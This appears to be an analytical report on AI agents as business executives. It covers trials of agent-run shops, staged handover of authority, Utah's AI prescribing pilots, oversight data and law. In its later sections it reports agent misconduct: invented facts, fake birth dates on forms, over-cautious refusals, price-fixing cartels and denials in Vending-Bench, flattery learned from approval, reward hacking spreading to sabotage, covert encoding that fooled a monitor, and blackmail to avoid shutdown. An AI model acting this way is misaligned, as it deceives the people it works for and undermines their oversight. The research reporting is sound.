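Faisal puts the typical rate for businesses run by people at about 4%, so an ordinary human seller with Fable's products and advertising costs might also have lost a little money. This is a rough estimate, because an established shop has a reputation that a three-day-old website lacks, and a person might have chosen a better product. Still, it supports Andon Labs' view that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

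The ranking is uncertain, partly because about half of Fable's total loss came from one business, which printed funeral programs. Randomly splitting the ten results from Fable and Astra into two groups of five would produce a gap between the averages at least as large as the actual one about a quarter of the time. The difference in style is clearer, since Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and Astra made none.

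### Which failures have shrunk

Of Claudius's problems, selling at a loss to please customers has decreased the most. Anthropic suspected that training its models to be helpful assistants had made Claudius too willing to grant requests. In the second phase, stronger instructions and the pricing procedure fixed much of this. A tool that always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item also helped.

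Memory has improved less. Claudius once announced that it would end its discount codes, then brought them back within days. A year later, Luna lost the staff schedule the day after the shop opened, and it also forgot its attendance policy. Saving information isn't enough if the agent has to remember to look it up. The purchase price helped Claudius because it appeared on the screen whenever it was needed, and a scheduling tool could likewise display the attendance rules next to each late arrival. MMM-Bench ended too soon to show whether newer models have less trouble with memory.

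Agents have become somewhat better at finding customers, at least when they have the right tools. The office vending machines didn't test this skill because their customers worked in the building. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents attracted 11 visitors between them, while the agents in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench made 12 sales. But the MMM-Bench agents could advertise on Google. Login errors had kept Bottleneck Labs' earlier agent from advertising through Apple or Meta. All 12 sales came from paid advertising, and none came from referrals or partners.

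Excessive caution is a newer problem, and it varies by model. Astra avoided risks that any business has to take, while Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. But Neon also lost the most money and promised customers things it did not yet have. Simply telling an agent to be bolder won't fix excessive caution, because the agent might start making promises like Neon's.

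The way agents invent facts has changed. Claudius seemed confused about what was real. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist and described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist either. On April 1, 2025, it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In MMM-Bench, Neon came closer to lying to get past an obstacle when it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to do so because the date would be false. A tool that checks account numbers could have caught Claudius's mistake, but checking facts won't stop an agent that already knows its answer is false.

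### What such small trials leave out

None of these businesses resembles a large organization. Luna had hired three people by the time of the dismissal, and the online companies had no staff. No agent had to divide a budget among departments, persuade a board or choose someone to run a division. The trials have also been either long or repeated, not both. Project Vend lasted many months but had only a few machines, run by the same agents, while MMM-Bench had 15 companies but lasted just over three days.

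For these reasons, a board can learn more from a failure in such a trial than from a success. An agent that forgets the attendance policy for a handful of workers is unlikely to keep track of a company's promises to its unions and lenders, unless people or other software track them for it. But running a vending machine perfectly, even for ten years, would not show whether an agent could judge a merger.

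Skyfall AI has a more ambitious plan to buy an existing company and put an AI in charge. If the purchase goes ahead, the agent would inherit staff, customers and habits that it didn't choose, as most new chief executives do. The acquired company's earlier accounts would also provide a comparison that a startup lacks. But one company's profits would still be too noisy to show how much the AI had contributed.

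### What a more informative trial would need

The most useful addition would be a comparison with people doing the same job. A researcher could randomly assign businesses, each with the same $1,000, rules and deadline, to agents working alone, people working alone, or people with an AI advisor. Without the human groups, nobody knows whether 15 losses out of 15 reflect the models' limits or the difficulty of making a profit in 77 hours.

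Each group would need more than five businesses. The average results for Fable and Astra were $113 apart, and the standard deviation within each model was about $138. By the formula used earlier for company-years, reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 24 businesses per group. Three groups of that size would need $72,000 in starting capital, most of which would come back if the losses resembled those in MMM-Bench. Detecting a $50 gap would take about 120 businesses per group.

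The trial should also last long enough for customers to return, complain or ask for refunds. Even three months would test an agent's memory and show whether its early spending paid off. As in a simulator, the agents shouldn't know the final date, because Bottleneck Labs' agent made most of its price cuts as its deadline approached. At the end, the researcher could sell each business, or have an independent buyer value it, so that the score reflects both loyal customers and unpaid bills.

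The accounts should include everything the business used, but MMM-Bench's losses leave out the cost of computing, which Andon Labs has not published. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, computing cost an average of about $400 per agent, nearly eight times what each agent spent on the business. If MMM-Bench's computing cost the same per hour, Fable's average loss would triple to about $630. Running an agent for a full year at that rate would cost about $49,000, which is in the range of a full-time wage, even though the rate comes from agents that were idle for most of their trial.

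The accounts should also include human help, both the hours people spend stocking shelves and the hours they spend fixing the agent's bad decisions. Researchers should record the exact wording of each intervention. Andon Labs could then restore copies of Luna to its state on the morning before the dismissal, ask half of them the leading question and the other half a neutral one, and count how often each group recommends dismissal. This test would cost very little and wouldn't put anyone's job at risk.

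## Handing over authority in stages

A company can give an AI agent authority over one kind of decision, such as supplier payments, and widen that authority as evidence of its reliability builds up. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four steps, from agents that only advise to agents that act independently within a company's policies, and recommends promoting an agent only after it has demonstrated reliability. A company that follows this advice still has to decide what counts as reliable and how much evidence to require.

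| Stage | What the agent does | What justifies the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records what it would have done, without acting | Independent reviewers find few serious errors in its choices | Nothing, since it has no authority to lose |
| Action after approval | Proposes each action, which a person approves or rejects | Few serious errors in its proposals, according to reviewers who also catch planted errors | A serious error of a new kind, even if the reviewer caught it |
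| Action with later review | Acts at once, and a person checks every case within days | Few serious errors, and no harm that the company couldn't undo | A serious error, or reviews that fall behind |
| Action within limits | Acts alone below set limits on money and reversibility, and a person checks a sample | Fresh evidence, before each increase in the limits | A breached limit, a rising error rate or an untested new model |

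### What each stage can show

In shadow mode, the agent gets the same documents as the manager, and neither sees the other's choice. Unlike an advisor, the agent can't influence the manager's decisions, which the company compares with the agent's. Suppose the agent shadows 400 supplier payments and makes the same choice as the manager in 380. The company will learn most from the other 20, which two experienced colleagues can judge without knowing which choice was the agent's. They should also review some of the 380, because the manager and the agent may have made the same mistake.

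Shadow mode can't show where the agent's choices would have led. If the agent would have withheld a payment that the manager made, nobody finds out whether the supplier would have stopped deliveries. The agent also never has to recover from its own mistakes, which agents trained by imitation tend to fail at.

Once the agent can act with a manager's approval, its choices affect the company, but good results may be due to the manager. If the manager rejects three disastrous proposals and approves 97 sound ones, the company's accounts will show no trace of the three bad ones. The company should therefore count errors in all the agent's proposals, including the rejected ones.

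Later review removes that protection, so it suits only actions that the company can undo before they do much harm. The amount at risk depends on how long actions go unreviewed. An agent that makes 100 payments a day of up to $1,000 each could misdirect $500,000 in a five-day week before a weekly review found the first mistake. A daily review would cut that to $100,000.

In the last stage, control over the agent comes mostly from limits on what it may do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) requires actions taken without approval to be reversible or to come with a way to reduce the damage. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) lets the agent act freely inside its limits, but the agent must ask a person when it is unclear whether they allow an action, and must either refer anything outside them to a person or leave it alone. The more serious the action, the more confident the agent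 has to be that the limits allow it.

An agent needs a monthly spending limit as well as a limit on each payment, because otherwise it could split a $50,000 order into 50 orders of $1,000. Companies can also easily overestimate what is reversible. A shop can restore yesterday's price in a minute, but it can't unsend an email that announced the new price to every customer.

Checking a random sample is less likely to catch errors when an agent makes few decisions, so a person has to check a larger share of that agent's work. Suppose an agent starts to get 1% of its decisions badly wrong, and a person checks a random 10%. If the agent makes 1,000 decisions a month, the month's sample has about a 63% chance of including an error. If it makes 100, the chance is about 10%.

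### Rules for promotion and demotion

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose an explicit rule for moving an agent up. They track each skill separately, so an agent that handles advertising well gains no authority over hiring. They divide its work into windows with equal numbers of outputs and measure ρ, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The agent moves up only if

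ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago) and ρ(now) ≤ a fixed limit

and a person authorizes the change. If the company has a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough of the agent's outputs must pass that too. Demotion needs no authorization. The system lowers the agent's tier by itself when corrections rise above a set rate, or when the agent meets cases too unlike those it has handled before.

It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, since an unnecessary demotion wastes some staff time and a late one could do far more harm. But under the promotion rule, an agent that needed no corrections from the start would never move up, because it can't improve on zero. A company could fix this by dropping the rule's first condition. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each experimental condition and had an AI model judge the quality of the answers. It didn't test whether the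 promotion rule picks out agents that deserve more authority.

A correction rate is a suitable measure for ordinary mistakes, which even a good agent will sometimes make. After a serious mistake, the company should return the agent to an earlier stage at once and keep it there until somebody understands the cause. The company should also demote the agent whenever it upgrades the underlying model, because the agent's good record came from the old version. The new version can work through the stored shadow-mode cases in a few hours and then restart at the approval stage.

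### How many clean decisions a company needs

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of making a serious error in every decision, and its errors are independent. The chance of no serious error in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the bound is roughly 3/n. With 300 clean decisions, a company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 clean decisions, or 150 manager-years if a manager makes 200 such decisions a year. A chain with 150 store managers could collect those decisions in one year by running the same agent beside every manager. One serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the agent would need about 470 decisions instead of 300 to support a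 rate below 1%.

The acceptable error rate depends on how much an error can cost. Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions a year, 1% of them are serious errors, and each can lose at most $1,000. The average loss from serious errors will be at most $2,000 a year. If each decision could lose $1 million, keeping the same average loss would require an error rate of 1 in 100,000, and the company would need 300,000 decisions without a serious error to support that rate. A low spending limit can therefore greatly reduce the amount of evidence needed.

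The calculation overstates the evidence for the agent's reliability when its decisions resemble one another. Three hundred price changes in a calm market are closer to one test repeated 300 times than to 300 separate tests, and if the agent misunderstands how customers behave in a shortage, the problem won't show until a shortage occurs. The company should record the conditions in which the agent built its record and reduce its authority when those conditions change.

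### Decisions too rare to test

A company that makes one acquisition a year would need 300 years without a bad one to support an error rate below 1%. Ten good acquisitions in a row would still be compatible with an error rate of 26%. Dismissals of senior staff are nearly as rare, and people may never agree on whether a particular one was a mistake. Both kinds of decision are hard to reverse, so later review doesn't help much. An agent could pass through every stage for prices, stock and advertising without making either kind.

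Boards often appoint people who have never led an acquisition, but they rely on more than those people's records. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that employees often refrain from things they have permission to do, because the action would be inappropriate or need someone else's approval. Supervision, professional duties and the prospect of losing money, a job or a reputation all encourage this restraint, and none of them applies directly to software. Human executives also make different mistakes from one another, whereas many companies using the same model might all overpay for acquisitions in the same year.

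A company can still test parts of the work. An agent could forecast next year's revenue for 300 businesses that other companies are buying, and the company could check the forecasts a year later. That would test the agent's ability to value a business, though not its judgment about whether to buy one.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

The medical startup Nolla Health is giving an AI authority in stages. Utah can waive some of its regulations for a limited time so that companies can test AI, and on October 5, 2026, Nolla began a pilot there in which an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's three stages.

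| Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to reach the next stage. By the 3/n rule, 100 patients without a serious event support a rate below 3%, and 500 support a rate below 0.6%. But the first 100 cases test the AI and two physicians together, since the physicians would stop a dangerous prescription. The agreement rate is a better measure of the AI itself, although five disagreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about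 10%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports, citing Nolla's chief medical advisor, that the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

Utah set a stricter standard for Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions and must refer any patient with signs of suicidality or mania to a clinician. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterward.

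A third company, Doctronic, was still in its first stage after seven months. Its AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Doctronic would fail a 95% agreement test by the first measure and pass by the second, so a company should choose its measure before the first decision. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review. Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals to be overly cautious, an error that a count of harmful actions would miss.

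In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

Companies could copy two terms from Nolla's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Nolla's permission lapses after 12 months unless somebody decides to extend it. The contract also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI causes. A company buying an executive agent could ask the developer to accept a similar liability clause, which would give the developer a reason to care about the agent's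 mistakes.

### How people loosen control in practice

Formal stages do little good if reviewers approve everything. The best data on this come from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This resembles moving from the approval stage to later review, except that each user decided alone when the agent was ready.

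Harder work also received less supervision. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Almost half of all actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Executives take irreversible actions throughout the day, such as sending messages to customers, suppliers and staff.

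Anthropic's later figures are less reassuring about human reviewers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

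Anthropic was arguing for that automatic check, and the testers had no projects at stake, so people guarding their own company might do better. But they would have to do several times better to provide much protection.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work. People seem to think harder about a few large choices than about many small ones. A company could therefore ask an executive to approve the agent's monthly advertising plan and let software check each purchase against it.

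Careless review also weakens the evidence for promotion. If reviewers notice only a share c of serious errors, the upper bound on the error rate becomes 3/(cn). With c at 13.6%, 300 decisions in which reviewers find no serious errors support an upper bound of only about 7%, and the company would need about 2,200 such decisions to bring the bound below 1%. The company can estimate c by planting errors, much as it could test an executive with flawed recommendations. Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors regularly.

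An agent's title may affect how closely people check its work. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) cites research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, who found that people caught 18% fewer errors in work described as coming from an "AI employee" than in work described as coming from a chatbot. Calling an agent the chief executive may therefore make it harder for a company to supervise.

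### What the law requires of people

Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI cannot hold a board seat there. The state's corporate statute has no such explicit rule for officers, such as the chief executive. But the board must manage the company or direct those who do, and it remains responsible for overseeing any agent to which it delegates decisions. Companies listed in the United States also need people to vouch for their accounts, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief to certify each annual and quarterly report and makes it a crime to knowingly certify a false one.

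Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, or outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute describes such an expert as a "person", so it is unclear whether the protection covers advice directly from an AI. A cautious board would have a qualified officer check the analysis and present it. Directors must also inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute presentation by its chief executive. A board that approved an AI's merger proposal as quickly would invite the same complaint. Delaware has since let companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

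The rules on hiring, promotion and dismissal vary more. No general federal law in the United States requires a person to make these decisions, but an employer is liable for unlawful discrimination whether a manager or a program caused it. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in such decisions. California's privacy rules give employers whose technology fully or substantially replaces human judgment until January 1, 2027, to provide notice and, in some cases, a way to opt out. Under those rules, a human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

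Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, as a dismissal does. It allows exceptions, such as when the person affected explicitly consents, but that person can then usually demand that a human reconsider. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an employer might break the law if its managers nearly always accepted an agent's recommendations on whom to dismiss.

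A separate EU directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end the accounts or contracts of people who work through online platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. The EU's AI Act goes further by classing systems that influence hiring, promotion, dismissal or the allocation of work as high-risk. Employers who use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Those duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so employers need to check which date applies to them.

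An agent that recommends dismissals in Europe should stay at the approval stage, however good its record is. The person who reviews its recommendations needs enough time and information to reject them.

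## How each route affects alignment

A company that widens an agent's authority in stages can check only some of the agent's decisions, and reviewers miss many of the errors in the ones they check. The company therefore relies heavily on the agent behaving well when nobody is checking. An executive agent is aligned if it follows the intent of the law and of its principals (the people it acts for, such as the board and shareholders), whether or not anyone is watching.

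Alignment differs from both competence and obedience. The café agent that ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove was incompetent, while the agent that billed strangers for work they had not ordered was misaligned. An agent that carried out Krafton's plan to avoid paying its earnout would have obeyed the chief executive but broken a contract. Each training method rewards different conduct and so makes different failures likely.

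### Copying executives' faults with their skills

A model that imitates executives learns their dishonest decisions along with their honest ones. Suppose 5% of a company's records come from managers who would mislead a lender 60% of the time, and the rest come from managers who would do so 2% of the time. A model trained on all of them has to guess which kind of manager it is imitating. If k is the kind of manager and s the situation, the model misleads the lender with probability

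p(mislead | s) = Σₖ p(mislead | s, k) × p(k | s)

With no other clues, this comes to about 5%. But if earlier emails in the conversation make a dishonest manager seem as likely as an honest one, it rises to 31%. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to explain how a few sentences of context can change a model's behavior.

Dearnaley's remedy is to label the transcript. People working with an AI would put tags around passages where the founder acted less wisely or less ethically than an aligned AI should. They could also explain what was wrong, what the founder should have done and how that would probably have turned out. The model would learn what the tags mean, and the developer would then have it generate only untagged behavior. If the labelers caught 80% of the misleading statements in the example, the model would mislead the lender about 1% of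 the time, or 8% after the suspicious emails.

In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues labeled pretraining text as good or bad. According to Castillo and colleagues' summary, this reduced undesirable output while preserving the model's abilities. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested a larger model, with 1.7 billion weights. They scattered a warning tag through passages that a classifier had scored as unsafe. As the model wrote, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of its possible continuations most likely to be followed by the tag.

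Even harmless training can erode a model's safety, so the team then trained the model briefly on school mathematics and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on ordinary web text, 23% for the tagged model without the search procedure, and about 8% for the tagged model with it. The rate was 20% for a version with the team's other safety data but no tags, so the tags seem to have helped only when the developers used them to steer the output.

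The team also found that training only on the safest text made the model easier to attack, with a 43.8% attack success rate, so deleting a founder's worst moments from a transcript could be a mistake. When the researchers added tags only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. A company that bought a finished model and fine-tuned it on a labeled transcript would be using this weaker method.

Adding good examples to the training text may improve alignment more than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and tested them on 4,174 questions about what an AI should do in a dilemma, such as whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Removing most text about AI from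 its training reduced this to 31%, but adding invented documents about AIs that behave well, equal to about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. The difference persisted after all the models received the same fine-tuning.

A developer could likewise write thousands of accounts of AI executives who tell lenders bad news promptly. Nobody has tested whether this would change what an agent does in the role, and Tice and colleagues measured only which of two answers a model picked.

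Labeling business conduct is also harder than labeling toxic text. A reader can spot a lie to a lender if the true figures are in the record, but may not know for years whether an acquisition was unwise. Labels can be graded or qualified, however. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes putting either a five-level quality rating or a written critique before each training document, and the labeler could express doubts in a critique.

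Castillo and colleagues replace the single good-or-bad label with 844 features and feed them to the model through a separate channel that its input text cannot change. Their model resisted hostile prompts that overcame other steering methods in comparable models. An executive agent would need this resistance because many people who write to it would want to influence it.

Labels are least reliable for plans unlike anything in the training data. Dearnaley accepted this and suggested teaching the model to treat very unfamiliar plans as harmful until proven otherwise. That is sensible for safety, but it would hold back an agent whose job is to invent a new kind of business.

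### Learning to please the person who approves

An advisor trained on executives' approval is rewarded for advice that seems good to them, whether or not it is. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Executives also judge advice under time pressure, and they have no answer key to check it against later.

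The same year, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. Some of the models learned to manipulate or deceive those users to get it. Even when only 2% of the users could be manipulated, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An AI advisor shared by many executives could flatter only the few who reward it, and checking its work with the others would not reveal the problem.

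This has also happened in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that such learning can be narrowly confined. The study rewarded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests that began with a particular opening. By the end of training, the model answered 96% of such requests harmfully, but under 1% of requests without the opening. In its written reasoning before 94% of the harmful answers, the model gave the grader's preference for full answers as a reason. If an executive rewarded an advisor for shading the truth only in letters to one regulator, the advisor might still pass every honesty test that didn't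 involve those letters.

Blind ratings by other experienced people remove the reward for flattering one particular executive, but the advisor can still learn what impresses the raters.

### Rewarding whatever raises profit

Training on profit strengthens any conduct that raised profit, including conduct the board would forbid if it knew. El and Zou (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Moloch's Bargain*, using two open models that wrote sales pitches for electronics. For each product, 20 simulated customers chose between two pitches, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers instructed the model to stay truthful.

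| Model | Training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

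These results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary's 6.3% increase in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% rise is from about 23 to about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's misrepresentation increased more, but its sales barely rose, so the sales test doesn't show that deception sold the products.

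El and Zou found a clearer effect in social media posts, where Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, though Llama's fell. Across sales, elections and social media, 18 of the 20 comparisons showed more misconduct after training. In a large company that sends a million sales messages, even a rise of 0.32 percentage points, as in Llama's sales pitches, would mean 3,200 more misleading messages.

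Even without such training, an instruction to maximize profit can lead to misconduct. Andon Labs tells models in Vending-Bench 2 that it will judge them solely on their final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied doing so.

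Later models have not improved steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less collusion and no deception, but also lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then described a model that lied to a supplier about a competing offer. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in Andon Labs' other simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten.

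Fable 5 already recognized that price-fixing was wrong. NeuronFeed reported that it called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". The phrase "even in a simulation" shows that it also recognized the market was simulated, so it might behave better in a real one, though some agents have broken rules in real businesses too.

Claude Opus 5 set a then-record balance while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that warranted refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke agreements with its rivals. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, as Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Such undercutting is a doubtful sign of misconduct, because the law is meant to make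 companies abandon price agreements.

An agent trained in a simulator with no regulators or lawsuits learns that misconduct goes unpunished. The designer can add penalties, but they have to be large. If a violation earns g and the simulated authorities catch it with probability q, the fine must exceed g/q to make the violation unprofitable on average. For example, a violation that earns $10,000 and has a 5% chance of detection needs a fine above $200,000. The agent may still learn to lower q by hiding what it does.

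Rewarding a model for cheating can also lead it to misbehave in unrelated ways. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on software that would help detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chats but not in agentic work.

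The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. A developer could tell an agent that a simulated market permits price-fixing, in the hope that it won't come to see itself as a lawbreaker. Nobody has shown that such an agent would obey the law in a real market.

### Rewarding decisions before their results arrive

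Process-based supervision rewards each step based on how good an overseer judges it to be, not on its eventual result. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a version from Google DeepMind, removes the incentive for schemes that need several steps (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

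MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval, A:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Suppose an agent proposes to sign a supplier. A panel scores the proposal, and training makes similar proposals more or less likely based on that score. The profit two years later never affects the score. If the agent chose the supplier because it planned to falsify that supplier's invoices later, training would not reward it for the hidden part of the plan.

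Farquhar and colleagues tested this on loan applications, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time, which meant the model could get more decisions right by cheating.

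Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to covertly encode nationality in the tone of its text. In one example, the rewritten text for a Welsh teacher praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the text for an English teacher with the same finances warned that she had little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not change its performance.

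The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still left them out, probably because the model already tended to avoid the subject. The experiment does show that a monitor can report almost no violations while an agent breaks the rule in most of its work.

The approval must not depend on results. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy through its tone and started cheating again. A board that raised its scores after seeing the quarterly profit would bring back the same incentive.

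This independence is also the method's main drawback. An agent trained this way has no incentive to learn a strategy that its overseer can't recognize as good. Suppose it chooses among ten options whose true values follow a bell curve. With perfect foresight, it would on average pick one about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the overseer's judgments have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true values, the option the overseer rates highest will on average be about 0.46 standard deviations above the mean. The agent can still surpass its overseer somewhat, because people can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have devised.

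For executive work, a panel's approval has the unusual benefit of arriving within minutes, so a developer doesn't have to wait years for a reward or work out which of 300 decisions produced it. The agent's strategy would be only as farsighted as the panel, but a profit score that mostly reflects luck isn't a very good training signal either.

MONA does not stop misconduct that earns reward in a single step, such as flattering the panel or misstating a forecast. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues have proposed reducing flattery by showing raters the simulated consequences of advice before they score it. Farquhar and colleagues object that rewarding consequences, even simulated ones, can bring back the multi-step schemes that MONA is meant to prevent. They did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems because they thought developers could still catch and correct those systems' misconduct. Their case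 for MONA is stronger when an agent controls a company's money.

### Character formed on other tasks

A developer who relies on transfer gives the executive role to a model whose character was formed by other training. Claude 4's skills carried over to agentic work better than its good conduct did. Nearly all of its safety training took place in chats without tools. When researchers gave it tools and access to a fictional company's email, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in the safety training.

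The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. The model's rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large brought it to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset did equally well, though its examples hardly resembled the test. In each example, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Claude Sonnet 4 had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without that revision, the rate was 19%.

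Learning to give others ethical advice improved the model's own conduct, which is encouraging for the advisor route. But that advice was carefully written for training. Training on logs in which an advisor helps executives get around their contracts might make the model's conduct worse.

Good conduct also has to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. One commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* doubted that the improvements would survive training for helpfulness or other abilities, which an executive agent would probably need. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating is rewarded. Dearnaley, who welcomed the results, estimates that such methods usually reduce misconduct about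 fivefold.

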